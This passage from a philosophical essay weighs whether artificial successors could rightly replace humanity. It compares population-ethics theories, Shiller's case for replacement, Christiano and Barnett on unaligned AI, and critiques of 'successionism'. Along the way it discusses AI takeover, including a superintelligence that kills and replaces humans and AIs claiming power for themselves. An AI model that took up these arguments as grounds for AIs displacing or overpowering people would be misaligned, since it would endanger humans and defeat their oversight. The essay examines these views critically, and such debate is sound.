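Unruh makes a different criticism in *Against a Duty to Make the Future Go Best* (2026). She accepts that we have duties to later people but denies that we have a duty to make the future as good as possible. This position could naturally rest on the common view that doing harm is harder to justify than letting it happen, which she examines in *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences* (2023). On such a view, we may not bury drums of toxic waste that will leak and harm people in 200 years, but we needn't spend our savings on making their lives wonderful.

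This helps to answer Greaves and MacAskill's point about climate change. Emitting carbon is something we do to later people, whereas declining to fund AI research only fails to help them. A government can therefore have a strict duty about emissions and considerable freedom about research funding. The answer still needs an account of harm like Harman's, because most of the people who suffer from a changed climate would not have existed without the emissions.

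It also has to deal with an argument from Mogensen and MacAskill that Unruh discusses. Even a trip to the shops changes who is born later, and some of those people will go on to injure others. If we count these injuries as harms we do, and harms weigh more than benefits, we seem to have a reason to do as little as possible. The obvious reply is that we are not responsible in the same way for injuries that we cannot foresee and that other people choose to inflict. This reply rightly does not excuse the case of the drums.

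Emma Curran starts from the complaint each future person could make against us. She argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism. Her *Longtermism and aggregation* reaches a similar conclusion for anyone who doubts that many weak claims can together outweigh a strong one. According to a summary of her earlier working paper, she does not discount future lives, but thinks future people's complaints are weak because our efforts are so unlikely to help any one of them.

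On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI gives each distant person at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of a better life. Spending the same money on bed nets would save about 250,000 people. The chance that a net saves any given child is also small, since most children who sleep under one would have survived anyway, but it is far larger than 1 in 100,000.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that tiny chances can create duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could hardly expect to make a difference to any particular person, yet may have had a duty to fight. They concede that nobody in this example gives up a chance to save many identified people. In a sharper case from Mogensen, we can either cure one dying patient or vaccinate a whole population against the disease. If small chances could never outweigh a certain rescue, we would have to cure the patient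 even if vaccination would save millions. But the vaccines are almost certain to save somebody, whereas on the figures given, the $1 billion spent on AI will almost certainly make no difference to anyone.

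## 1988 to 2026: what each theory says about non-human successors

Many of the 10²⁴ future people in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate might not be people in the ordinary sense. In a footnote, they use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". Including digital minds raises the number of lives in the largest future they consider from 10³⁶ to 10⁴⁵, a billionfold increase.

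Bostrom has used "humanity" more broadly still, to mean "Earth-originating intelligent life", with no condition about moral status. Torres points out the odd result that a superintelligence that killed and replaced us all would not have caused human extinction on this definition, if humanity goes extinct only when nothing that counts as humanity is left. The same is true on Greaves and MacAskill's definition if the superintelligence had our moral status and counted as our descendant. Torres accepts that people who use these definitions could still call the event a horrible catastrophe. But two people can agree that we should avoid "human extinction" while one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is trying to build its replacement.

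Torres is right about the ambiguity, but that doesn't make the broad definition a bad one. Greaves and MacAskill define the word, and their definition suits anyone who thinks welfare is what matters. Problems arise when people take a claim made in one sense and apply it in the other. For example, someone who tells a survey that human extinction would be bad is probably thinking of beings like herself, and may not be consoled to learn that software would fill the galaxy instead.

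### Humans at 50 or others at 80

Suppose the eight billion people now alive live out their lives at an average welfare level of 60. They are then followed by either ten billion humans at level 50 or ten billion artificial beings at level 80, who are conscious and enjoy their lives. For simplicity, nobody comes after them in either case. The third line of the table is discussed later.

| Option | Eight billion living people | Ten billion who follow | Total welfare |
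|---|---|---|---|
| Human future | 60 | humans at 50 | 980 billion |
| Peaceful succession | 60 | others at 80 | 1,280 billion |
| Violent succession | 30 | others at 80 | 1,040 billion |

Choosing between the first two options is a different-people choice. Depletion takes decades to produce an entirely different population, but here the two later populations have no members in common from the start. The non-identity argument therefore applies in full. If we choose the human future, the humans at level 50 cannot say they would have been better off as machines, because they would not have existed if we had chosen the machine future.

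On the total view, peaceful succession is better by 300 billion. If Parfit's principle Q covers any being whose life can go well or badly, it gives the same ranking, because both outcomes contain the same number of lives.

A presentist has no reason to prefer human successors to non-human ones if the living fare equally well in both cases. A necessitarian agrees, because which later population exists depends on what we do. Both views therefore leave the choice to the wishes of living people. But if getting what we want is part of our welfare, and most of us want grandchildren, then the living do not fare equally well in both cases.

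Narrow views permit either option. They allow us to choose a human future but give it no special protection, since they would also permit us to create artificial beings at level 1 in place of humans at level 80.

Wide views favour creating the artificial beings. Meacham's rule pairs each of the ten billion humans with one of the ten billion artificial beings, so creating the humans would leave each with welfare 30 lower than their counterpart's. Refusing to pair humans with machines would need a separate justification, because the rule already pairs strangers who need have nothing in common.

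It is hard to condemn Depletion and stay neutral about succession, because the theories that most easily explain what is wrong with Depletion favour the artificial beings. Theories that allow us to prefer humans have trouble explaining what is wrong with Depletion.

The verdicts also depend on the populations being the same size. Greaves and MacAskill use estimates on which the Earth could support 10,000 times as many lives a century if digital life is possible. On the total view, that many digital beings would be better than humans at level 50 even if their own level were only 0.006, which is a version of the repugnant conclusion. Averagism, a critical level of 10 and Meacham's pairing all favour the humans here.

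### Killing the living to make way

In violent succession, somebody kills everyone now alive about halfway through their lives, and the same artificial beings follow. Eight billion people lose 30 levels each, or 240 billion in total. Under all of these theories, the killing is harmful and violent succession is worse than peaceful succession, in which the same beings exist and the living do better.

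The theories differ on whether anything could make up for the loss. For a presentist, nothing in the example could, because the artificial beings don't count. On the total view, their extra welfare more than makes up for it. If peaceful succession were impossible, the total view would rank killing everyone above the human future, by 1,040 billion to 980 billion. Meacham's rule gives the same ranking, at least if we add nothing to it about killing, because the killing does 240 billion units of harm and the human future does 300 billion.

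Narrow views that treat different populations as incomparable have a less obvious problem. On these views, violent succession is worse than peaceful succession but perhaps not worse than the human future, because the change in who comes later may cancel the harm to the living. Broome called this greedy neutrality. A narrow theory based on people's complaints does better, since eight billion people could complain about the killing and nobody could complain about the human future.

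Most people would add that we may not kill someone merely to bring about a better outcome. Someone who holds the total view as a claim about value can add this too, but as a separate principle. On the total view alone, enough welfare can outweigh the loss from killing everyone.

### Moravec's children and Shiller's replacement

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed a succession of this kind in *Mind Children* (1988). He described intelligent machines as descendants of our minds rather than our genes, and expected them to surpass us. He also imagined surgery that would gradually move a person into a machine. If people could survive that, some of the successors would be us, and a presentist would have to count their welfare.

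Good parents hope that their children will do better than they did, which makes the comparison with children attractive. But parents usually love their children before they know how they will turn out, and we have no such bond with machines that nobody has built. The machines would have to deserve that attitude for the comparison to justify anything.

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, needs no such bond. He assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy. His argument then starts from something most people believe about cases like Depletion:

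1. We should not benefit ourselves at a far greater cost to later generations, even if our choice changes who they are.
2. If so, we should also greatly improve the lives of later generations when it costs us comparatively little.
3. Artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans, and could use the same land, energy and materials more efficiently.
4. So, once we can create them, we should let humanity end and give them the resources.

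The argument depends mostly on its second step. A natural objection is that spoiling someone's life is worse than failing to improve it. Shiller replies that this distinction hardly applies when our choice settles who will exist. There are just two possible populations, one with better lives than the other, so a duty not to choose the worse one is also a duty to choose the better one. He adds that nearly every large policy both helps and harms later people, so if only the harm counted, hardly any policy would be permissible.

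Shiller rules out force and suicide. He imagines each human generation being smaller than the last, with the final humans enjoying the company of their artificial offspring. He would leave everyone free to have children. He doesn't say we have a duty to die out, only that it would be "the good and decent thing". For the sake of diversity, he would allow small communities of humans to carry on.

He considers the objection that we could improve human beings instead. He replies that it is probably easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that did not evolve to be repaired, and that human bodies would still need a lot of space and food. The first claim seems odd given his assumptions, because a civilisation that can design a happy mind to order could presumably do much to help unhappy people.

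Shiller suggests three ways to resist the argument. We could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever recognise one. We could say that humans have some value that nothing else could replace. Or we could say that we owe later generations little, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents.

He passes over more moderate positions such as Mogensen's Non-Requiring View, which never obliges us to replace a happy population with a happier one. The replacement Shiller describes is also more like waiting for a child with exceptional eyesight than like waiting to avoid blindness, since without it human lives would go on about as well as they do today. In a footnote, Shiller replies that when everything depends on our choice, there is no settled course of history to measure improvements against. That is a good reply to someone who relies on where history was heading anyway,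 but it is less effective against someone who thinks that a good human life is good enough.

Shiller's principle also applies only if we would lose comparatively little, and if Scheffler is right about how much we rely on posterity, we could lose a lot. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such beings could instead make our lives more meaningful by giving us a collective afterlife much like the one Scheffler describes. This benefit probably varies by project. A composer could gain a great deal from successors who listen to music, but a cancer researcher has little to offer beings who cannot get cancer.

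### Christiano: children or corporations?

Shiller considers successors that we design, but we might also get successors by accident. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered AIs that do not try to do what their makers want, and asked which of them we should still be content to see inherit the future. He thought this might be the highest-impact question in moral philosophy at the time.

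Christiano's question is different from whether an AI's welfare matters, because an AI, like a person, could deserve our kindness and still be a terrible successor. He thought that people who would be happy for our AI descendants whatever they did were comparing them to children, though a comparison to corporations would be just as accurate. He imagined an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximising its equivalent of profit, a passage that Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) quotes and disputes.

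Barnett replies that the machines in the automated PepsiCo might be conscious and enjoy their work, just as a civilisation of conscious machines could take satisfaction in making paperclips. He sees no great moral difference between wanting a paperclip and wanting a luxury watch. He also expects AIs that learn from human writing to pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. And he doubts that humans in control of AI would do much better by total utilitarian standards, because most people want comfort for themselves and their families, and few aim to fill the universe with happy beings. He thinks that in either future, whether the working machines were conscious would depend mainly on economic efficiency.

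He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, making AI share human preferences may be roughly neutral. He still favours such work because it would benefit people alive now. He thinks extinction caused by AI would be bad mainly because those people would die.

Christiano had answered part of this in replies to readers. He thought an AI's preferences mattered far more than its own experiences, because its preferences would shape everything it built. If it made things that were conscious and happy only by chance, their total value would probably be small compared with what a civilisation that aimed at good lives could achieve.

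This seems right but incomplete. Barnett shows that an unaligned future could contain plenty of welfare, but on the total view the amount matters enormously. His better point is that a human future might not aim at good lives either. Nobody has much evidence about how much of its resources humanity would devote to good lives.

Welfare that arises by accident could also be negative. Animals feel pain partly because it steers their behaviour, and an AI with no concern for welfare might find something similar useful in its workers. Many person-affecting theories would then no longer be neutral, since anyone who accepts the procreation asymmetry has a reason not to create miserable successors, whatever the alternative.

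Even if we knew how to build an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, Christiano would rather build one that does what we want, because we could still hand over the future later, after more thought. A total utilitarian has little reason to object to spending a century on the question, since on Bostrom's 2003 reasoning such a delay would lose almost none of the future's value, provided that other dangers don't end humanity in the meantime.

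### Sutton and the universe's point of view

Some advocates think a handover is coming regardless of the philosophical arguments. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that succession, either to AI or to humans enhanced by it, is "inevitable". His argument has four steps: no government or organisation gives humanity a single agreed view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

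Even if every step of the argument is true, it does not establish whether succession would be good, and Sutton accepts that it could go well or badly. He welcomes it for separate reasons. He describes the arrival of designed minds as one of four great stages of the universe, after dust, stars and life, and says "we should be proud" of bringing it about. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* says people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

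Sutton asks us to take "the point of view of the universe", a phrase Sidgwick used to say that one individual's good matters as much as another's. But Sutton's stages concern what things can do, such as copy themselves or design others, and he doesn't mention whether the designers are happy. A universe of intelligent machines that felt nothing would apparently complete his fourth stage, though Sidgwick, who counted pleasure and pain, would give it no value.

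Sutton says "It's our choice" whether to regard AIs as part of humanity. In his view, we can call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or be horrified. Patel replies that Nazis were human, and that we would be alarmed to hear that the next generation would be Nazis. This shows that calling a successor one of us doesn't settle whether to trust it with power.

Sutton also warned against feeling that we should always have things our way because we were here first, and said that any change should be voluntary. That condition is hard to reconcile with his four steps, because if succession will happen whatever anyone wants, nobody can prevent it by refusing.

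Daniel Faggella interviewed Sutton in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, part of a series on how to define and create a "worthy successor".

Sutton also argued, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Someone who opposes replacing humans can agree, if the systems have interests. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten us. That gives even people who would welcome successors one day some reason to be slow to create such systems.

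### Successors that feel nothing

The worked example assumed that the artificial beings were conscious and lived at level 80. If they had no experiences, a hedonist would say they had no welfare, and the total view would favour the humans.

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) suggest that even successors like these might be worth having. Unlike Shiller, they want humanity to survive, and they propose artificial successors as a fallback in case something slow and unstoppable, such as a changing climate or a series of incurable viruses, is about to wipe us out. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a robot studies a seriously ill girl so that it can take her place if she dies. Humanity could likewise build robots that copied particular people, or that carried on our knowledge and better habits.

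Lavazza and Vilaça would prefer these robots to be conscious but doubt that we could achieve this in time. They argue that robots without experiences would still save part of what extinction would destroy. The robots could behave well towards one another, and might one day restart life from chemicals or guide evolution towards beings that can feel. But the possibility that they would bring about such life is a reason to value them as a means, as we might value a seed bank.

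In his reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Erler asks whether we would want extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker. We might finish a great novel or master the piano, but we would be unaware of doing it, and no conscious being would read or hear the result. He thinks few of us would want this. He then imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, making great advances in science and culture with no conscious being there to notice.

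Erler's examples are the biggest problem for people who value achievement for its own sake, like those in Parfit's second group who would mourn the sciences and the arts. If a proof has value whoever finds it, then a world of unconscious provers has some value. Most of us probably feel it has very little, which suggests we value discoveries largely because somebody understands them. The examples don't refute every theory of welfare on which experience is unnecessary. Someone who thinks satisfying desires makes a life go well could say that a machine with desires but no feelings has a welfare level above zero.

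Erler also grants that we could survive as unconscious machines if personal identity consists of memories, beliefs and desires, and none of these requires experience, but he finds those assumptions unpersuasive. If we could survive as conscious machines, he says, human extinction could be "benign", because people would survive the end of their species. A presentist could welcome that kind of succession for the sake of people now alive.

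He also makes a practical objection. If the danger is a rogue AI, the successors would need enough power to stop it from interfering with them, and a network of friendly machines that powerful could probably have saved humanity in the first place. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that the rogue AI might itself be a successor of sorts, since humans made and taught it. Erler sees little reason to expect much of a successor built purely as a tool.

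### How sure would we need to be?

In the worked example, suppose the artificial beings have level 80 if they are conscious and level 0 if they are not. Their expected level equals the humans' 50 if the probability of consciousness is 62.5 per cent. On the total view, someone who is 60 per cent sure they are conscious should therefore keep the human future, even though she thinks the alternative is probably better.

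Nobody knows how to estimate such a probability with much confidence. Greaves and MacAskill say that leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for digital consciousness. Barnett points out that octopuses and humans may have evolved consciousness separately, since their last common ancestor was a very simple worm. That is evidence that consciousness doesn't require a brain like ours, but it is weaker evidence that computer chips could be conscious, because octopuses are still animals with nerve cells.

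Questioning machines may not reveal much about whether they have experiences. One proposed test checks whether a machine can make sense of ideas such as reincarnation or swapping bodies, which beings with inner lives tend to find natural. Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. These models are trained on a great deal of human writing about souls, so passing would show little.

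Some people would not be satisfied even if they were certain about the successors' consciousness and welfare. Suppose the ten billion successors spend their lives in tanks, in a state of dreamy contentment at level 80, and never learn or make anything. On the total view, this outcome is as good as one with ten billion scientists and musicians at the same level. Someone who wants the sciences or choral singing to continue will think these are the wrong successors. She might prefer less happy ones who cared about some of the same things she does.

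Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting a machine-learning algorithm select which human traits to pass on, partly because people would disagree and there might be no time to vote. They expect it to keep our rationality and our aversion to harming others, and to leave out our antisocial tendencies. But somebody has to define what counts as a good selection, and a designer who cared only about happiness might choose the tanks.

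## 2006 to 2026: whether humans may favour a human future

Anyone who cares only about welfare has no reason to mind whether happy successors are human. Many people do mind, and the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams argued that they need not apologise for it. In *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published after his death, Williams (2006) begins by denying that there is any cosmic point of view from which things are important. He thinks people who feel insignificant compared with the universe are wrong to suppose that human life has failed some cosmic test, because there is no such test.

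Human beings are still important to one another. Someone who rescues a child before a dog only has to believe that children matter more to us, not that they matter more in absolute terms.

Williams also attacks impartiality itself, which may be all that Sidgwick's "point of view of the Universe" means. Utilitarians often imagine an ideal observer who takes on all the suffering in the world equally, and they ask us to correct our narrow sympathies to match his. Williams replies that taking on so much suffering would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. His objection is weaker than it sounds, because he considers only an observer who wants as little suffering as possible. An observer who also took on everyone's happiness might want to preserve the planet.

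Critics call a preference for human beings "speciesism", by analogy with racism and sexism. Williams thinks the preference works differently from those prejudices. When racists had to defend themselves, they made claims about intelligence or character, which were false but looked like reasons. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without needing a further reason, such as their intelligence. Singer would base our concern on properties such as self-awareness and rationality instead, but Williams asks why those should count. If they count because we value them, we value human beings too. If they count because it is simply better that the universe should contain them, we are again appealing to cosmic importance.

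### Aliens who know best

Williams imagines alien visitors who are benevolent, fair-minded and much better than us at running peaceful societies. At first they want only to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some cultural peculiarities. Then they conclude that we cannot change, and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Some humans collaborate on principle, and others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams expects the utilitarians to collaborate, because they might see their own wish to resist as another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left is then "Which side are you on?"

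In his view, the resisters appeal to loyalty to their species. We already rely on this idea whenever we treat someone specially because she is human. We rarely state it, because no other creature on Earth can make the same appeal for its own species.

The example is a weaker test of species loyalty than it seems, because the aliens propose to remove living people. Those people have a complaint unrelated to their species, and on most theories they may resist. A better test would be a peaceful succession in which the aliens' happier young take over the Earth after everyone now alive has lived a full life. Anyone who still resisted would be relying on loyalty to humans, the wish for grandchildren, or both.

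### Loyalty to a species and loyalty to a race

Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who argues that we have duties to radically enhanced humans and other posthuman beings. Savulescu objects that racists and sexists could appeal to race and sex just as Williams appeals to humanity. They could drop the false claims about intelligence and say only that these are their people. Singer made a similar reply to Williams in 2009. He pointed out that people ask "Which side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts to make dissent look like disloyalty. He answered that he is on the side that does what is right, even in the fantastic case where that meant removing us.

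Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, and that a fact about what we value can be fundamental even if it could have been otherwise. This clears Williams of a historical mistake, but it doesn't answer Savulescu's main point, since racism defended with no reasons would be no better than racism defended with bad ones.

Williams granted that people can argue about the merits of any group loyalty. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, teaching notes on his lecture, therefore asks which loyalties are acceptable. The notes add that someone who denies that humans matter more is also judging from a human point of view, so giving up the cosmic point of view favours neither side. *Bernard Williams: A Reminiscence* treats the lecture as a defence of how we use animals and concludes that loyalty to one's kind cannot justify all the practices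 Williams presumably wanted to defend. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, thinks readers have misunderstood Williams.

We might judge a loyalty by what people use it to justify. Reading bedtime stories only to your own children is fine, but giving them jobs at a public hospital because they are yours is not. Racism is wrong largely because racists deny other people what they are owed. If merely possible beings have no claims, declining to create successors denies no one what they are owed. Keeping conscious machines in servitude because they aren't human would be much closer to racism. Loyalty to humans is therefore easier to defend before any artificial minds exist than afterwards.

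### Three reasons to prefer a human future

People who want a human future may have quite different reasons, which are easy to confuse because they all favour the same outcome.

| Reason | Who has it | Loss of welfare it could outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial: humans are likelier to have good lives or good values | everyone | none |
| Partial: humans are our own kind | humans only | depends on how strong the loyalty is |
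| Conservative: humanity exists and is valuable | everyone | some, but not any amount |

For someone who counts only welfare, the impartial reason to favour a human future is a forecast that it will contain more welfare. That reason cannot justify accepting less welfare, and it no longer holds if the forecast changes. It was one of Christiano's reasons for caution, and an alien could share it. We can find out whether it is someone's only reason by asking whether she would still prefer humans if she learned that the machines would be happier and kinder.

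Partiality can justify accepting less welfare. In the last section's choice between ten billion humans at level 50 and ten billion artificial beings at level 80, counting human welfare 1.6 times makes the two equal. A parent who saves her own child rather than two strangers gives her child more weight than that. But if the Earth could support 10,000 times as many artificial beings at level 80, the weight would have to be 16,000, and few people are that loyal to their species.

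Partiality could instead be a permission to favour our own. Parents may spend their evenings on their own children, no matter how many other children would enjoy the attention. Perhaps we may likewise leave the future to humans, no matter how many machines we could create. Numbers would then matter much less. Like partiality towards near descendants, this permission would not excuse harming others.

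Partiality also helps with the problem, raised in the last section, that theories which condemn Depletion tend to favour artificial successors. The people who live later are human under both Depletion and Conservation, so loyalty to humans favours neither. Someone can therefore hold a wide view like Meacham's, condemn Depletion because it leads to worse lives, and give humans extra weight only when the alternative is not human.

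Reasons to favour one's own side don't settle disputes between sides that each have such reasons. *Alignment and succession: the ideology of successionism* includes the claim that you and your lineage may go on living and holding power even if someone has "proved" that something else is "more optimal". It also includes the reply that AIs could say the same for themselves and take everything. Williams thought that even principles we shared with the aliens might not tell us how to live together, and that the best we could do might be a non-aggression pact.

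The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the conservative reason in an essay published in 2011. He thought we should be inclined to keep valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. Someone who would melt down a fine statue to cast a slightly finer one has failed to appreciate the statue. But he thought a replacement could be enough of an improvement to justify the exchange. His view adds to Frick's claim that humanity has final value, because someone could accept that claim and still exchange humanity for something with more final value.

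The resisters can offer this reason even to aliens who are right that the universe would be happier without us. The aliens have no reason to be loyal to humans, but they have a reason not to destroy something valuable, just as we have a reason not to destroy a coral reef. The difficulty is that this reason protects anything valuable that already exists. Williams remarks that other hominid species have disappeared, "probably with our assistance". Neanderthals could have used Cohen's argument against us, and artificial successors could one day use it against whatever comes after them. A conservative can reply that the disappearance of the Neanderthals was a real loss, and that it does not justify losing humans as well.

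### Panickssery on her own kind

Since 2025 the argument has moved to online essays about "successionism", the view that AI is our rightful heir and should take over the world even if we die out. Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She objects because she prefers her own kind, a preference she describes as hardwired. She would not sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them.

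Like the example of the aliens, this one includes harm to living people, so it doesn't isolate the preference for one's own kind. Panickssery compares partiality to humans with partiality to family, but partiality to family sets people against each other, and she agrees that it would be odd to expect you to prefer her family to yours. She does expect others to join her in preventing humanity's end, because partiality to humans gives every human a reason to want the same thing.

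One reader replied that he has a hardwired preference for defeating and hurting those who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. Another called this a bad analogy, because an urge to hurt people gets in the way of our other aims. But the first reader is right that even if evolution explains why we have a preference, we still have to decide whether to endorse it. He added that people can love beings who aren't their kin, and that before accepting a successor he would want to meet it and find that it brought him the kind of joy that a child at play does.

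### Chimps, llamas and the speed of change

Panickssery accepts very gradual change to humanity, provided that each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. She compares this to our evolution from "chimps". She would object if the chimps had instead raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and taken over the planet.

The history of languages offers a similar contrast. In Roman Gaul, Latin replaced Gaulish, because at some point parents who spoke Gaulish had children who didn't. Latin later turned into French, but gradually enough that every generation could talk to its parents and children. We say that Gaulish died out and that Latin lives on in French and Italian, even though Cicero would have struggled to understand either.

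The conservative reason depends heavily on how our successors come about, whereas the impartial reason depends on this only if it affects how good the later lives are. If masons replace every stone of a cathedral over eight centuries, it is arguably still the same cathedral, but a better one built in its place is a different cathedral.

But gradual change isn't always safe. If each generation cared 1 per cent less about music than its parents did, hardly anyone would notice, but after 300 generations only about 5 per cent of the interest would be left. Someone who loved music would have lost nearly all that she hoped would last, even though nobody had replaced anybody.

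It is also unclear whether slowness itself matters. Readers asked Panickssery about a faithful computer simulation in which her family would live and evolve at enormous speed until their distant descendants came out to repopulate the world. She thought this might be fine if the simulated people were truly her family and every generation really lived, because she values her children apart from any grandchildren they may have. She was less sure about editing her own genes, one at a time, until she became her own remote descendant. If the fast simulation is acceptable, what matters is an unbroken line of people who value those who come next, however fast the generations pass.

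Artificial successors need not belong to any such line, but they might carry on our languages, sciences and jokes. Suppose we had to choose between biological descendants who have forgotten every human language and care about nothing we care about, and machines that still write novels in Welsh and argue about Sidgwick. People who prefer the machines are attached mainly to a culture and can extend that attachment to them, while people who prefer the descendants are attached to a family or a species and cannot. Many of us would be torn, which suggests that "our own kind" covers several attachments that have always gone together until now.

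Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the word "successionism" hides how many people in Silicon Valley want our species to give way. Successionists want to build machines that would displace us. Others want to transform themselves, for example by uploading their minds, and many of them reject successionism. Torres counts both groups as pro-extinctionist, and doubts that unmodified humans would last long beside either kind of successor, because we would consume resources and be useful to no one. That assumes the successors would keep only what was useful to them. People keep ancient woodlands and look after elderly relatives for other reasons, and successors who felt some loyalty to us, or shared Cohen's respect for existing things, might keep us too.

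### Kulveit on why the idea spreads

Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, asks why people would come to believe successionism, not whether it is true. Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and this conflicts with the wish almost everyone has to be the hero of their own story. The thought that machines will make us obsolete is also sad. A story in which AIs are our children, or the next step in inevitable progress, relieves both discomforts. Kulveit therefore expects such stories to spread whatever their merits, and hopes that people who notice their appeal will be better able to resist it.

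A reader objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and that one could write much the same essay about belief in AI risk. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about pessimistic ideas, and granted that he could have used several examples. The objection also applies to our preference for our own kind, which evolution would have given us whether or not we were entitled to it. If an unflattering origin discredited a belief, Panickssery's view would be discredited along with Sutton's.

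Kulveit gives some direct arguments in an appendix. He says that people defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default are good. He also thinks that we could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and should do so before deciding whether to hand anything over. These are impartial arguments for delay, and a patient successionist could accept them.

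### Eigenism

Panickssery draws a line around her own kind, whereas Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that concern should vary by degree. An agent should add up the wellbeing of every being, *w*, after multiplying it by that being's connectedness to the agent, *c*:

*S* = Σ *c* × *w*

Under egoism, *c* is 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else, and under utilitarianism it is 1 for everyone. Hendrycks wants something in between. He describes a person's identity, or a community's, as a mosaic of pieces of information such as memories, skills and shared history. Your connectedness to the mosaic is the fraction of it you carry, with the credit for each piece divided among everyone who carries it. A memory that only two friends share therefore counts for a lot, while knowledge of English counts for almost nothing.

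Hendrycks uses this to resist an AI version of the repugnant conclusion, in which a hundred trillion AIs with lives barely worth living replace a billion flourishing humans. As an invented example, suppose the humans have a welfare level of 100 and the AIs a level of 1. Suppose also that half of the human community's mosaic is general knowledge that every AI has too, and the other half is history and relationships that only the humans have.

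| Population | Total view | Eigenism |
|---|---|---|
| The humans alone | 100 billion | 100 |
| The humans and the AIs | 100.1 trillion | about 50.5 |
| The AIs alone | 100 trillion | 0.5 |

Adding the AIs makes things worse because they take nearly all the credit for the general knowledge and have much lower welfare. Hendrycks concludes that new minds should join us gradually, through particular roles and relationships, and that AIs should not have much autonomy until they have. He compares the alternative to a mayor of Chicago selling the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels intense bliss.

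The table also shows that the fractions never add up to more than one, so the result is a weighted average of welfare. Eigenism therefore has the same problem as averagism, which counts adding a happy person as bad if that person lowers the average. A child who shares the community's culture reduces everyone else's fractions, so the total falls if the others are better off than the child.

Partiality by degree of connection also applies among humans. A chatbot with ten years of your private conversations could be more connected to you than a person in a country you have never visited. Hendrycks says a stranger's welfare still counts for something, but many people will think it should count for more than a chatbot's.

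Eigenism also does not rule out replacement. If later humans at level 50 would carry the whole mosaic, successors at level 80 would be better once they carried more than 62.5 per cent of it. Hendrycks admits that he has no final answer on how to measure connectedness, and asks whether all information should count or only psychological contents. The choice matters a great deal, because our genes would count only if all information does.

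### What surveys have asked

No survey seems to have asked a representative sample directly whether they would accept artificial successors. The closest is a 2026 Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults. According to *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), the poll presented the hopeful futures that AI companies describe, not the disasters. Of the respondents, 67 per cent viewed an AI-run future negatively, 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI.

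These answers show that most Americans don't want AI to govern them, but not what they think should happen after they are gone. Someone who rejects a world run by superintelligent AI is presumably picturing her own life in it, and might feel differently about conscious machines that arrive long after her grandchildren have died.

The Sentience Institute, a think tank that wants people to extend moral concern to more beings, has surveyed Americans about sentient AI since 2021. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, reports that in the latest results 68.9 per cent agreed with the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". Only 37 per cent would include AIs in humanity's moral circle, and 85 per cent wanted sentient AI to be subservient to humans. The share who thought AIs deserve respect fell from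 about 75 per cent in 2021 to 63 per cent.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in the 2021 survey, 69.2 per cent agreed that robots and AIs "may be harmful to" future generations of people, but only 50.7 per cent that they may be harmful to "me personally". In 2023, 47.9 per cent agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". People who expect AI to do harm may oppose AI successors for impartial reasons, and these percentages don't measure how many would still object if the successors were harmless and happy.

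In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), some participants watched a video arguing that robots could have conscious minds, and others watched one arguing that they could not. Those who saw the first video expected to be more comfortable in a shop or restaurant staffed by robots, and were more interested in having a robot as a companion, even though participants found the second video more convincing. So some of the resistance to robots seems to come from doubts about whether they have minds, and better evidence of machine consciousness might reduce it. But accepting robots as staff or companions is very different from accepting them as humanity's successors.
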